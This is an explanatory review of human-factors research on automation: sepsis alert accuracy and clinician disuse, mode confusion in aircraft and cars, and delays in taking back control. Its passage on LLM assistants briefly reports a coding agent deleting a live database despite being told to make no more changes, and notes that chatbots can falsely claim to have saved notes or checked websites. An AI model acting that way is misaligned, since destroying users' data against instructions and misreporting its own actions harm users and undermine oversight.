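Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, only 12% of alerted patients went on to have sepsis, so staff would have to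 evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

Many of the true alerts were also of little use. Epic had defined the onset of sepsis as the moment when clinicians intervened, so the model learned to predict what clinicians had already noticed. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom staff had not promptly given antibiotics, or one in every 38 patients it flagged. A doctor who ignored this model would rarely have harmed anyone. It would be unfair to call that disuse, because disuse means neglecting automation that would have helped.

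Clinicians did lose patience with the sepsis model's alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan paused them in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many, although the pandemic had also filled the wards with very sick patients. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

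Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. The new version is clearly better, but it still raises about three to seven false alarms for every true one, depending on the site. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within 12 hours.

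The base-rate formula reproduces these results well. At the Michigan site, 4.1% of patients had sepsis and specificity was 83%, so the formula gives 13% of alerts as true, matching the observed rate. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, only 1.8% had sepsis, but specificity was 96%, so the formula gives about 22%, close to the observed 20%. Cleveland's alerts were correct more often even though sepsis was rarer there, so a low base rate alone doesn't determine how reliable an alert is.

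Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues recommended this to reduce the burden of alerts, but noted that it can't make them more accurate. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that muting could make them less accurate. They ran the second version of the model silently at three Boston-area hospitals, without adapting it to local patients. It produced 24 false alerts for every true one when they counted each prediction separately, which is closer to what a clinician sees. When they simulated eight hours of muting, the model became barely better than chance at telling who was about to develop sepsis, probably because early false alarms had silenced later, useful alerts.

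Wearable monitors have had the same problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) found 48 studies that examined alerts from these devices, and 30 of those studies reported mainly negative effects. Nurses sometimes ignored the alarms or switched them off.

### A sepsis alert that clinicians read

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, is the main counterexample. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covers two years of its use at five hospitals, where 2.1% of patients had sepsis. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts. They confirmed 38%, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022).

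Patients with sepsis also died less often when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* puts the adjusted difference at 3.3 percentage points, but notes that clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly. They may confirm alerts sooner in straightforward cases, where patients may be more likely to survive anyway. Several of the researchers also stood to earn money from the system. Even so, the result refutes any claim that clinicians will inevitably ignore alerts about rare conditions.

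The alerts that clinicians wrongly dismissed tended to concern complex patients or those with unusual symptoms. These patients may benefit most from a second opinion, so a high overall response rate can conceal harmful disuse.

### Predicting too much trust and too little

If researchers predict both automation bias, where a doctor obeys a wrong alert, and disuse, where a doctor dismisses a correct one, they can claim success whatever the doctor does. Critics found a similar circularity in the word "complacency". Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, acknowledged that people often make both errors and proposed a framework to explain why. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traced the two errors to shared causes, such as misjudging how useful the machine is. Those causes help to explain an error afterwards,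 but a forecaster has to say in advance which way people will misjudge. Parasuraman and Riley admitted that individual differences and interactions between causes made such predictions difficult.

The false-alarm rate is the main reason people respond differently to an alert's alarms and its silence. In the example of 10,000 patients, the alert stays silent for 8,920, of whom only ten have the condition. Its silence is therefore right 99.9% of the time, but its alarms are right only 8% of the time. Someone who learns from experience will come to dismiss the alarms and trust the silence. The engineering researcher Joachim Meyer called acting on an alarm "compliance" and trusting its absence "reliance". One person can comply too little with a machine's alarms and rely too much on its silence, so the two warnings don't contradict each other.

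The theory also predicts that people will follow a machine's positive advice more readily when more of it is right, and the available cases fit that prediction.

| System | How often its alerts or advice were right | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| "Very severe" drug-interaction alerts | Seldom, judging by the pharmacists' reviews | Overrode 88% |
| First Epic sepsis model | 12% at Michigan | Acknowledged 13% at one health system |
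| TREWS | 38%, as judged by clinicians | Evaluated 89% |
| Skitka's laboratory aid | 94% of its instructions | Followed 65% of the wrong ones |

This is suggestive, but the rows measure different things in different places. Opening an alert is also a much smaller commitment than obeying it. The TREWS figure is partly circular, because clinicians who trust a system may confirm more of its alerts. Henry and colleagues found that differences between clinicians were most strongly associated with whether they took up an alert, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

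Workload does not reliably predict which error a person will make. A busy person may stop checking a machine that works, as participants in the complacency experiments did, or may dismiss its warnings to save time. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested the second possibility with records from 112 primary care clinicians, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. Clinicians with more patients or more visits were no less likely to accept alerts. But the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and clinicians who received more repeats for the same patient also accepted fewer. Cause and effect may be partly reversed here, since a reminder that a doctor ignores is likely to appear again. The researchers found no sign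 that clinicians grew tired of a new reminder over the months, which is evidence against the idea that familiarity alone makes clinicians ignore alerts.

The effort of checking an alert could matter more. A doctor who remembers that a patient tolerated a drug can dismiss a warning in a second, whereas checking a printed ECG diagnosis means reading the trace. Wiener and Curry's paper describes a case where there was no time to check. As a DC-9 was about to lift off from Denver in 1976, its stall warning went off falsely. Both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on takeoff before, so by the cry-wolf rule they should have ignored it. They aborted the takeoff and ran off the end of the runway, because continuing in an aircraft that couldn't fly might have been much worse. People evidently consider how bad a mistake would be as well as how often the alarm is wrong. But Wiener and Curry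 asked when operators would check an alarm without answering the question, and the hospital studies didn't vary the effort of checking while keeping accuracy the same.

### Scores

| Prediction | Kind of claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People ignore alarms that have often been false (Wiener and Curry) | Existence | Borne out |
| Alarms multiply until they overload the operator (Wiener and Curry) | Condition | Partly borne out |
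| When danger is rare, most alarms are false even from a sensitive detector (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba) | Condition | Borne out |
| False alarms are the common cause of disuse (Parasuraman and Riley) | Condition | Partly borne out |
| Workload affects whether people use automation (Parasuraman and Riley) | Condition | Partly borne out |
| A person with an alarm outperforms a person alone only if false alarms are fairly rare (Sorkin and Woods) | Net | Untestable so far |

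Wiener and Curry's point about overload mostly described cockpits in 1980, and the evidence only partly supports it as a forecast for hospitals. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were less likely to accept reminders when they received more of them per visit, but they also cite an influential earlier review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

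Parasuraman and Riley's explanation fits the drug warnings and the first Epic model. The evidence supports it only partly, because many of the overrides were justified and researchers have mostly compared existing hospitals and clinicians rather than changing the false-alarm rate and measuring the effect.

Workload gets partial credit for the laboratory results on complacency, since the number of patients made no difference to how clinicians treated alerts.

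The last claim comes from a 1985 analysis by Robert Sorkin and David Woods, which *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* summarises. Testing it in a hospital would require comparing patients' outcomes with and without alerts at several false-alarm rates. The sepsis studies measured how accurate the alerts were, or how patients fared when clinicians responded promptly, so they do not test the claim.

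## Confusion about which mode a system is in

False alarms can also put an organisation off installing a warning system. After trials in the 1970s produced many nuisance alarms, the French airline Air Inter chose not to fit ground proximity warnings. It later began buying the equipment, but by January 1992 it had not installed any in its Airbus A320s.

On the evening of 20 January, one of those aircraft was approaching Strasbourg on autopilot. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the captain had briefed a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The aircraft instead descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain about 45 seconds later, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

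Pilots set both kinds of descent with the same control and read them in the same small window. In one mode "-3.3" meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, while in the other "-33" meant a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 880 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have been descending nearly four times as fast as the crew intended.

Investigators thought it highly probable that the crew had used the wrong mode, but couldn't prove it. They also found that the two pilots had barely communicated and had left out required callouts. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* includes the commission's view that the design of the controls could have contributed. Airbus later changed the display so that the same vertical speed would appear as "-3300".

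### How a mode error happens

A mode error is an action that follows from mode confusion, such as turning off the television when you meant to start the DVD player. Simple machines such as early word processors did nothing until the person pressed a key, and the mistake was usually visible at once. Sarter and Woods argued that cockpit automation had made such errors easier to commit and harder to notice.

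The number of modes had grown, and a flight management system offered at least five ways to change altitude. Some modes also changed without a command, for instance to keep the aircraft from flying too slowly. A pilot could also change the mode as a side effect of doing something else. Before a 1990 crash at Bangalore, the pilot of an A320 selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude set earlier. Because of that timing, the selection triggered a mode that idled the engines and ignored programmed altitude limits. The crew did not discover what had happened until ten seconds before impact.

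The display showed the mode, but only as a short label, and pilots had to piece together the whole system's state from several such labels. A pilot who doesn't expect a change has little reason to check for one. They may then do something that suits the wrong mode, or fail to step in because they think the automation is handling things. Since the system can fly for a long time unaided, the consequences may not appear for many minutes. Researchers call unexpected behavior by the system an "automation surprise."

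### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots on a simulated one-hour flight in a Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had considerable experience flying the type, and six were finishing their training on it. Before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed, the autothrottle is still driving the engines towards takeoff power, so it pushes the throttles forward again if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. Sixteen of the 20 described pulling back the throttles, reversing the thrust and braking, but didn't mention the autothrottle. The other four disconnected it, one of them only because he thought that was standard procedure.

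Only one pilot could predict the full sequence of mode labels during takeoff. Seven did not know any way to leave the automatic approach mode, which a pilot might have to do quickly to avoid another aircraft. When the researchers cut the radio signal that guides the descent, the signal's markings disappeared from the main display, but some pilots took several minutes to notice.

Most of the pilots handled routine tasks well, such as changing the route. Gaps in their knowledge appeared in situations they might not meet for years, and some pilots were unaware of these gaps. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

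Experience prevented some errors. Five of the six trainees entered a new target, such as an altitude, but forgot to switch on the mode that would follow it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods suggested that pilots were treating the system like a human colleague, who would understand that a new target was an instruction to go there.

The study is better evidence of gaps in pilots' knowledge than of how often confusion endangers a flight. The researchers designed the flight to expose those gaps, and the pilots only described how they would abort the takeoff. Two said they would have held the throttles back by hand, which could have worked. But concern about mode confusion was widespread in aviation. The journalist David Learmount reported that a team of experts had given it as their prime example of an accident waiting to happen.

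### Forecasts for cars

In *The road to automated driving*, Martens and van den Beukel (2013) expected similar confusion in cars that people could drive either by hand or with automation. They reasoned that everyone knows who is in charge when either the driver or the car does everything, so confusion would arise at the levels of automation in between. They also expected modes to change without the driver doing anything. For example, a system for traffic jams might switch off as the car sped up, and a motorway system might or might not be available to replace it.

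Researchers pointed to the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground near Nantucket in 1995. Its GPS antenna had become disconnected, so the navigation system was showing where the ship should have been instead of where it was. The only sign that the system had changed modes was two small letters on a display.

Casner, Hutchins and Norman wrote in 2016 that drivers would have to know which tasks the automation was handling and which were still theirs.

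Banks and Stanton (2015), in *Discovering driver-vehicle coordination problems in future automated control systems*, instead thought mode error was "less relevant to driving" because drivers would quickly learn the system's states. They expected automation surprises to become more common, and to affect experienced users more than beginners because experienced users had firmer expectations. They based this on only two drivers, who tried a prototype on a British dual carriageway. The beginner thought the system was on when it was off, and the experienced driver was surprised when it behaved unexpectedly.

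### Drivers on public roads

In a study published in 2017, Endsley drove a Tesla Model S for six months and recorded her experiences, which included mode confusion and unexpected interactions between modes. One driver's experience can't show how common these problems are, but Endsley was a leading expert on them, so not knowing about the risk can't explain why she had them.

Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, in *Is partially automated driving a bad idea?*, filmed 12 people who each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about 40 minutes on English roads. Four drivers were confused about the mode, five times in all, each time believing Autopilot was on when it was off. One wanted to see whether the car would leave the motorway by itself and held his hands just off the wheel in case it went wrong, not realising that he had already switched Autopilot off with a slight turn of the wheel. When the car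 failed to take the exit, he put his hands back and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it."

Another driver had an automation surprise when Autopilot warned of a collision with a stationary car in a turning lane, which the driver didn't consider a hazard. The driver took over and left Autopilot off for the rest of the trip, so a surprise can also lead to disuse.

Five confusions in about eight hours is a high rate, probably higher than in everyday driving. The researchers prompted the drivers to hand over and take back control at certain points, which gave them extra chances to make a mistake.

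Cars that offer both Level 2 and Level 3 give drivers more to keep track of. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, had 16 people drive a modified Volvo on a highway in Gothenburg, Sweden. The participants had to keep their hands on the wheel at Level 2 but could let go at Level 3. A person hidden in the back seat drove during the Level 3 stretches. The researchers had explained both systems beforehand.

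| What drivers did | Times | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off Level 2 by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Took their hands off the wheel at Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel at Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Were unsure of the mode after taking over from Level 3 | 3 | 3 |

Drivers also tried 19 times to start Level 3 where it wasn't available.

Some of this behaviour may not be confusion. A cautious driver might keep hold of the wheel at Level 3 while knowing it isn't necessary. In two of the 11 hands-off cases, the driver's hands hovered near the wheel, apparently to test the car. The accidental switch-offs are more worrying, because the drivers noticed them only after some time and didn't understand what they had done.

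*Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025) reanalysed the same drives, along with what the drivers said during and after them, to find the causes of the confusion. It counted 25 cases of mode confusion among eight drivers and attributed 24 to a misunderstanding of what each system was for. Each driver had used two displays, one of which the researchers had designed to make the modes and the driver's duties clearer. Fifteen cases occurred with that display and ten with the other. These numbers are too small to show that the new display was worse, but correctly labelling a mode can't help a driver who misunderstands what the mode does.

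Feldhütter and colleagues (2018), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that people made more mode errors when they alternated between partial and conditional automation than when they had only partial automation. In the Gothenburg study, all three cases of uncertainty after Level 3 happened at the driver's first takeover, which fits Banks and Stanton's expectation that people learn. But some drivers repeated other errors, such as switching off Level 2 by accident.

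### The crash in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. Condon (2026) reports in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and the car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed.

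Both accounts could be true, because a driver can override a system's speed control while still thinking the system is on. If he believed the car was controlling its speed when his foot was controlling it, this was a fatal case of mode confusion.

But other explanations also fit. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver told police he had passed out. It also reports that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", which might suggest that he sped up on purpose, though a search can't show what he intended that evening. He could also have mistaken the accelerator for the brake. A Tesla executive quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said that the accelerator was still down after the impact. That would fit a faint or the wrong pedal, but it doesn't rule out confusion about the mode, because the car's data can't show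 which mode he believed it was in.

### Why crash records rarely show it

Nobody knows how often mode confusion causes crashes. Investigators can recover a car's settings, but they usually have to infer which mode the driver thought it was in from the driver's actions or later statements. The driver may be dead, may not remember, or may have a reason to blame the car.

A driver's behaviour often doesn't show whether they are confused about the mode. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (Plum and Shi, 2025) gives the example of a driver who answers a text message at Level 2. The driver may think the car is at Level 3, which is mode confusion, or may know the mode and take the risk, which is deliberate misuse. A camera would record the same behaviour in both cases. The paper also notes that researchers have no standard way to measure awareness of driving modes, so even careful studies may count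 different things.

Some of these crashes may never enter the statistics on automated driving. US carmakers must report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use in the 30 seconds before the crash. If a driver tries to switch the system on, fails and lets go of the wheel, the car could crash without the system having been in use, and this would look like an ordinary crash by an inattentive driver.

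Most mode errors probably end harmlessly. At the rate Banks and colleagues observed, someone who drove for 200 hours a year would be confused about the mode roughly 125 times. Drivers crash far less often than that, so they must either make fewer errors with practice or correct nearly all of them in time. Banks and Stanton noted that their two drivers' problems would have gone unnoticed if the drivers hadn't been describing their thoughts aloud.

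### Modes in LLM assistants

An assistant built on a language model can have true modes if it has distinct states in which the same request has different effects.

Permissions on coding agents are the clearest case. Many agents can be set to propose a plan, to ask before each change, or to act without asking. If a user types "tidy up this folder", the agent may list suggestions in the first setting and delete files in the last. Someone who thinks the agent is only planning when it can act without asking makes much the same mistake as a pilot who reads a vertical speed as an angle.

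Memory settings can cause the same confusion. An assistant with memory on may use a remark about the user's health in a conversation weeks later, but not if the user made the remark in a temporary chat. A user who is wrong about the setting might reveal something they wanted to keep out of later chats, or count on the assistant to remember something it never saved.

An AI assistant's tools and model version can change without a command, as cockpit modes do. An assistant may select automatically whether to search the web, so the same question can produce an answer from today's news or from old training data. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its software switched automatically between a faster model and one that reasoned for longer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the switching had failed for part of a day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". This was an automation surprise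 for users. It would have led to a mode error if someone had trusted an answer to a difficult question because they thought the stronger model had produced it.

The analogy is looser when the supposed mode exists only in the conversation. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin told Replit's coding agent to make no more changes, but it deleted a live database. The software didn't enforce his instruction, so it wasn't a mode. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then said the company was working on a real mode that would let users plan with the agent without putting their code at risk. An assistant that answers the same question in two different ways hasn't necessarily changed mode either, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

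Asking a chatbot about its own settings is an unreliable way to learn them, because it can write that it has saved a note or checked a website when it has done neither. The pilots didn't have this problem, since cockpit labels normally show the system's actual state, even if pilots overlook them.

No one seems to have published a count of how often users make these errors. Researchers could get one by adapting Sarter and Woods's method. They would interrupt people at work, ask what the agent can do without permission, and compare the answers with the agent's settings.

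### Scores

| Prediction | Kind of claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers of partly automated cars will be confused about what the car is handling (Martens and van den Beukel) | Existence | Borne out |
| More modes make it harder to keep track of the system (Sarter and Woods) | Condition | Partly borne out |
| Mode error matters less in driving because drivers quickly learn the modes (Banks and Stanton) | Condition | Untestable so far |
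| Training people to use the modes in realistic situations reduces errors (Sarter and Woods) | Remedy | Partly borne out |
| Clearer displays reduce mode errors (Sarter and Woods) | Remedy | Untestable so far |

The first verdict is based on small studies, but they included a production car on public roads, and all found the predicted confusion. None can show how many crashes this confusion causes.

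Sarter and Woods's prediction about the number of modes gets partial credit because only one comparison has tested it directly, and nobody has tested it in everyday driving.

Banks and Stanton could still be right. To find out, researchers would have to follow a group of new owners for months and count their mode errors. Novakazi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of people driving newly bought cars with Level 1 and Level 2 systems. The study found that drivers' perception of a system determined how they understood and used it, but Novakazi and colleagues give no error counts from it.

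Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which trained drivers made fewer mode-related errors than untrained ones. These findings support training in general, but not specifically the practice in rare situations that Sarter and Woods wanted.

The Gothenburg result suggests that clearer displays may not help, but the researchers didn't set out to compare displays. Airbus's extra zeros addressed a different problem, because the Air Inter crew presumably knew the difference between an angle and a vertical speed.

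## Taking back control after being out of the loop

A driver who knows exactly which mode the car is in may still have trouble taking over from it. Bainbridge thought this was because people who control a process by hand remember few raw readings and mostly remember the conclusions they have drawn from them, such as where the temperature is heading and what to do if it gets there. An operator who has only been monitoring hasn't drawn these conclusions, and drawing them takes time. Bainbridge predicted that an operator who had to act quickly would therefore act on minimum information.

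Endsley and Kiris expected people to recover from a failure more slowly when the machine had been doing more of the work. Casner, Hutchins and Norman applied the idea to cars, predicting that drivers with less to do would be caught "even more unaware" when a problem arose. Neither prediction included a time in seconds.

To take over from automation, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand the situation, and act. If a car's steering assistance cuts out on a bend, for example, the driver has to notice the drift, realise that the assistance has stopped and that a lorry is alongside, and turn the wheel by the right amount. The out-of-the-loop problem mainly affects understanding, while inattention mainly delays noticing and lack of practice mainly makes the action itself worse.

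### Recovery in the laboratory

Endsley and Kiris tested five levels of automation on a series of navigation decisions. Depending on the level, participants decided alone, or an expert system recommended an option, acted on its choice if the person agreed, acted unless the person objected, or did everything itself. When the system failed and people had to decide for themselves, those who had been using full automation took longest.

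The researchers also tested what people knew about the situation. Those with full automation could report the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what the facts meant. This is good evidence for Bainbridge's explanation, because it suggests people had seen the information without working through it. However, a slow decision in this experiment put nobody in danger.

In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) described a faster task. Thirty students tried to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen, and there were always too many to eliminate. A computer helped at one of ten levels, which differed in how the student and the computer divided the work of watching the screen, thinking up strategies, choosing between them and carrying them out. In some ten-minute trials,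 the computer handed full control back to the student three times, for a minute each time. While the computer was working, students eliminated the most boxes when it only helped carry out plans they had made themselves.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, reported that students recovered less well from failures when the computer had been carrying out the actions. But across all ten levels of automation, the overall amount of automation had almost no consistent relationship with recovery. Designers therefore need to know which parts of the task the machine takes over, as well as how many.

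Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated, then correlated that ranking with how well people performed. A correlation of +1 would mean performance always improved with more automation, and −1 that it always got worse.

| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
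|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after people had to resume the task | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

This pattern became known as the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation can still be better overall. For example, a more automated system that saves a minute on every routine job but adds an hour to the recovery from each failure still saves time if it fails less than once in 60 jobs. In an aircraft, however, an hour saved on routine work can't make up for a few seconds lost in an emergency.

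The average for recovery combines studies with conflicting results. Five of the nine found that recovery got worse with more automation, three found no relationship, and one found an improvement. The method also counted any difference that wasn't statistically significant as a tie, so the correlations measure how consistent the effect was but not how many seconds people lost.

Onnasch and colleagues found a much stronger effect, −0.90, when they compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also helped choose or carry out an action. They recommended keeping people involved in decisions wherever recovery is a serious concern. The advice is sensible, but only two of the six experiments in that comparison measured recovery, and both came from members of the same research team.

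Also, most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured recovery after a failure, and it found no relationship between recovery and the degree of automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the out-of-the-loop effect among licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control room simulator. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they reported that the crews' awareness rose with more automation, and they found no sign that crews handled failures worse.

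Some of the researchers behind the pooled analysis objected. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, noted that a valve in the plant failed during the nuclear experiment, but the automation, a computer system that guided crews through procedures, kept working and could help them deal with it. In the awareness test, operators had to say which readings were important, so someone who knew the plant well could pass without knowing whether a particular valve was open. With eight crews in each group, the experiment might also have missed a real effect. The crews' own ratings did suggest more out-of-the-loop problems at higher levels of automation.

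The objection about the valve is strong, since a person doesn't have to take over from a machine that is still working. But there is still little evidence that the lumberjack effect occurs in experts, and Wickens and colleagues accepted that the evidence for complex workplaces was ambiguous. The effect is reasonably well established for novices doing laboratory tasks. Experts may not show the effect because they know better what to look for, or researchers may not yet have tested them properly.

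### How long drivers take

At 110 km/h, a car covers about 31 metres a second, so it travels about 150 metres during a five-second takeover. If the driver then has to stop, hard braking on a dry road takes roughly another 70 metres.

Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of takeovers from automated driving, most of them in simulators. Drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds to respond, during which a car at 110 km/h travels roughly 80 metres. The averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.7 seconds to nearly 20. Drivers took longer if they had been holding a device or looking at something other than the road, and less time if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover in the experiment. Response times also tended to vary more between drivers where the average was longer. A carmaker has to allow for the slowest drivers, so an average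 is of limited use.

Studies usually measure takeover time up to the moment the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button, which can happen before the driver understands much about the situation. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided faster but generally drove worse, as Bainbridge's prediction about rushed operators implies. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator took up to 40 seconds to steady their steering after an automated system handed back control, long enough to travel more than a kilometre at 110 km/h.

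Drivers take longer to resume control when they aren't in a hurry. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), drivers who faced no emergency took between about 2 and 26 seconds. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 papers on people and automation, also reported slower takeovers when people felt no time pressure or were doing several things at once. Takeover time therefore isn't a fixed human limit, because it depends partly on how long people think they have.

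In most of these experiments, a sound or a message announced the takeover, so drivers didn't have to notice the need for it themselves. Real cars have not always given such an alert. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, described Level 2 cars in which a small steering-wheel symbol turned from green to grey when the system stopped working properly. If there was no sound, a driver who was watching the road as instructed might notice only when the car began to drift. They cited an experiment in which the automation failed just before a curve and drivers couldn't keep the car on the road. Drivers studied by de Winter, Stanton and colleagues reacted quickly to a stop sign, a pedestrian or a braking car, but often failed to react to an automation failure when the car was moving slowly.

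Bainbridge asked for automatic systems that "fail obviously". She also warned that an automatic controller could compensate for a growing fault, hiding it until it was too late to correct. Two years later, in February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot countered the uneven thrust and kept the wings roughly level while the aircraft slowed. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

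Simulator studies may overestimate how long drivers take to resume control. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) compared 26 drivers in a simulator with 12 who drove a Tesla on a motorway. The drivers on the road generally resumed control faster, though the two sets of results were strongly correlated. But both groups were responding to a prompt, and an owner who hasn't had one in months could well be slower than either group.

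The best test of Endsley and Kiris's claim for driving is also a simulator study, by Niklas Strand and colleagues (2014). They staged failures in which the automation didn't slow the car properly. Drivers coped worse if the automation had been controlling both steering and speed than if it had been controlling speed alone.

### A crash in Tempe and a stall over the Atlantic

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. The employee had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone, and looked up about one second before the impact. The system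 sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The employee didn't notice the danger in time, so we can learn little from the crash about how long she would have needed to understand it. The crash does fit Casner and his colleagues' prediction that automation would catch drivers unaware. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber's supervision of its test drivers. Uber had recently cut the employees in each car from two to one and, to limit false alarms, had programmed the car to wait a second before reacting to an emergency.

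Air France Flight 447 is a clearer example of failed understanding. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the copilots noticed immediately and took the controls. He pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators concluded that the crew never recognised the stall.

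Extra time by itself would therefore not have saved the flight. But being out of the loop was only one possible cause of the pilots' confusion. The speed readings disagreed, and neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The stall warning also stopped when the aircraft became very slow and restarted when the copilot lowered the nose. Crews on other Airbus aircraft had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and continued safely.

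Bainbridge proposed different remedies depending on how quickly a failure develops. If operators have several minutes, they can work out what is happening and then act. If they have less time, they need a response they have practised thoroughly on a realistic simulator, which gives them time to think. Airbus pilots had a procedure of this kind for unreliable speed readings, but the Air France crew didn't carry it out. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

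The Tempe car belonged in the last group and lacked such a response. Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car so it wouldn't interfere with Uber's own system. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with the emergency braking switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

### Cars that ask for help

At Level 3, drivers may stop watching the road but must take over when the car signals them to. Carsten and Martens called the distinction between Levels 2 and 3 tenuous, and wondered how drivers who weren't watching the road could know what to do.

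Carmakers have released Level 3 cautiously. Honda leased 100 such cars in Japan in 2021, Mercedes-Benz began selling its system in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed in 2024. The early versions worked only in slow traffic on certain motorways. The United Nations regulation for these systems requires the car to handle sudden hazards itself while it is driving, and to stop if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. The driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond. In that time, a car covers about 170 metres at 60 km/h, the regulation's original speed limit, and about 360 metres at 130 km/h, which a later amendment allows.

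Ten seconds is more than most drivers in the experiments needed to respond, though less than Merat's drivers needed to steady their steering. The rule that the car must handle sudden hazards matters more, because it follows Bainbridge's principle of not relying on a person when only seconds are available. But these cars provide little evidence about her predictions, because there are few of them, they have mostly driven slowly, and their makers don't appear to have published how quickly or how well owners take over.

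### Finishing work that a language model started

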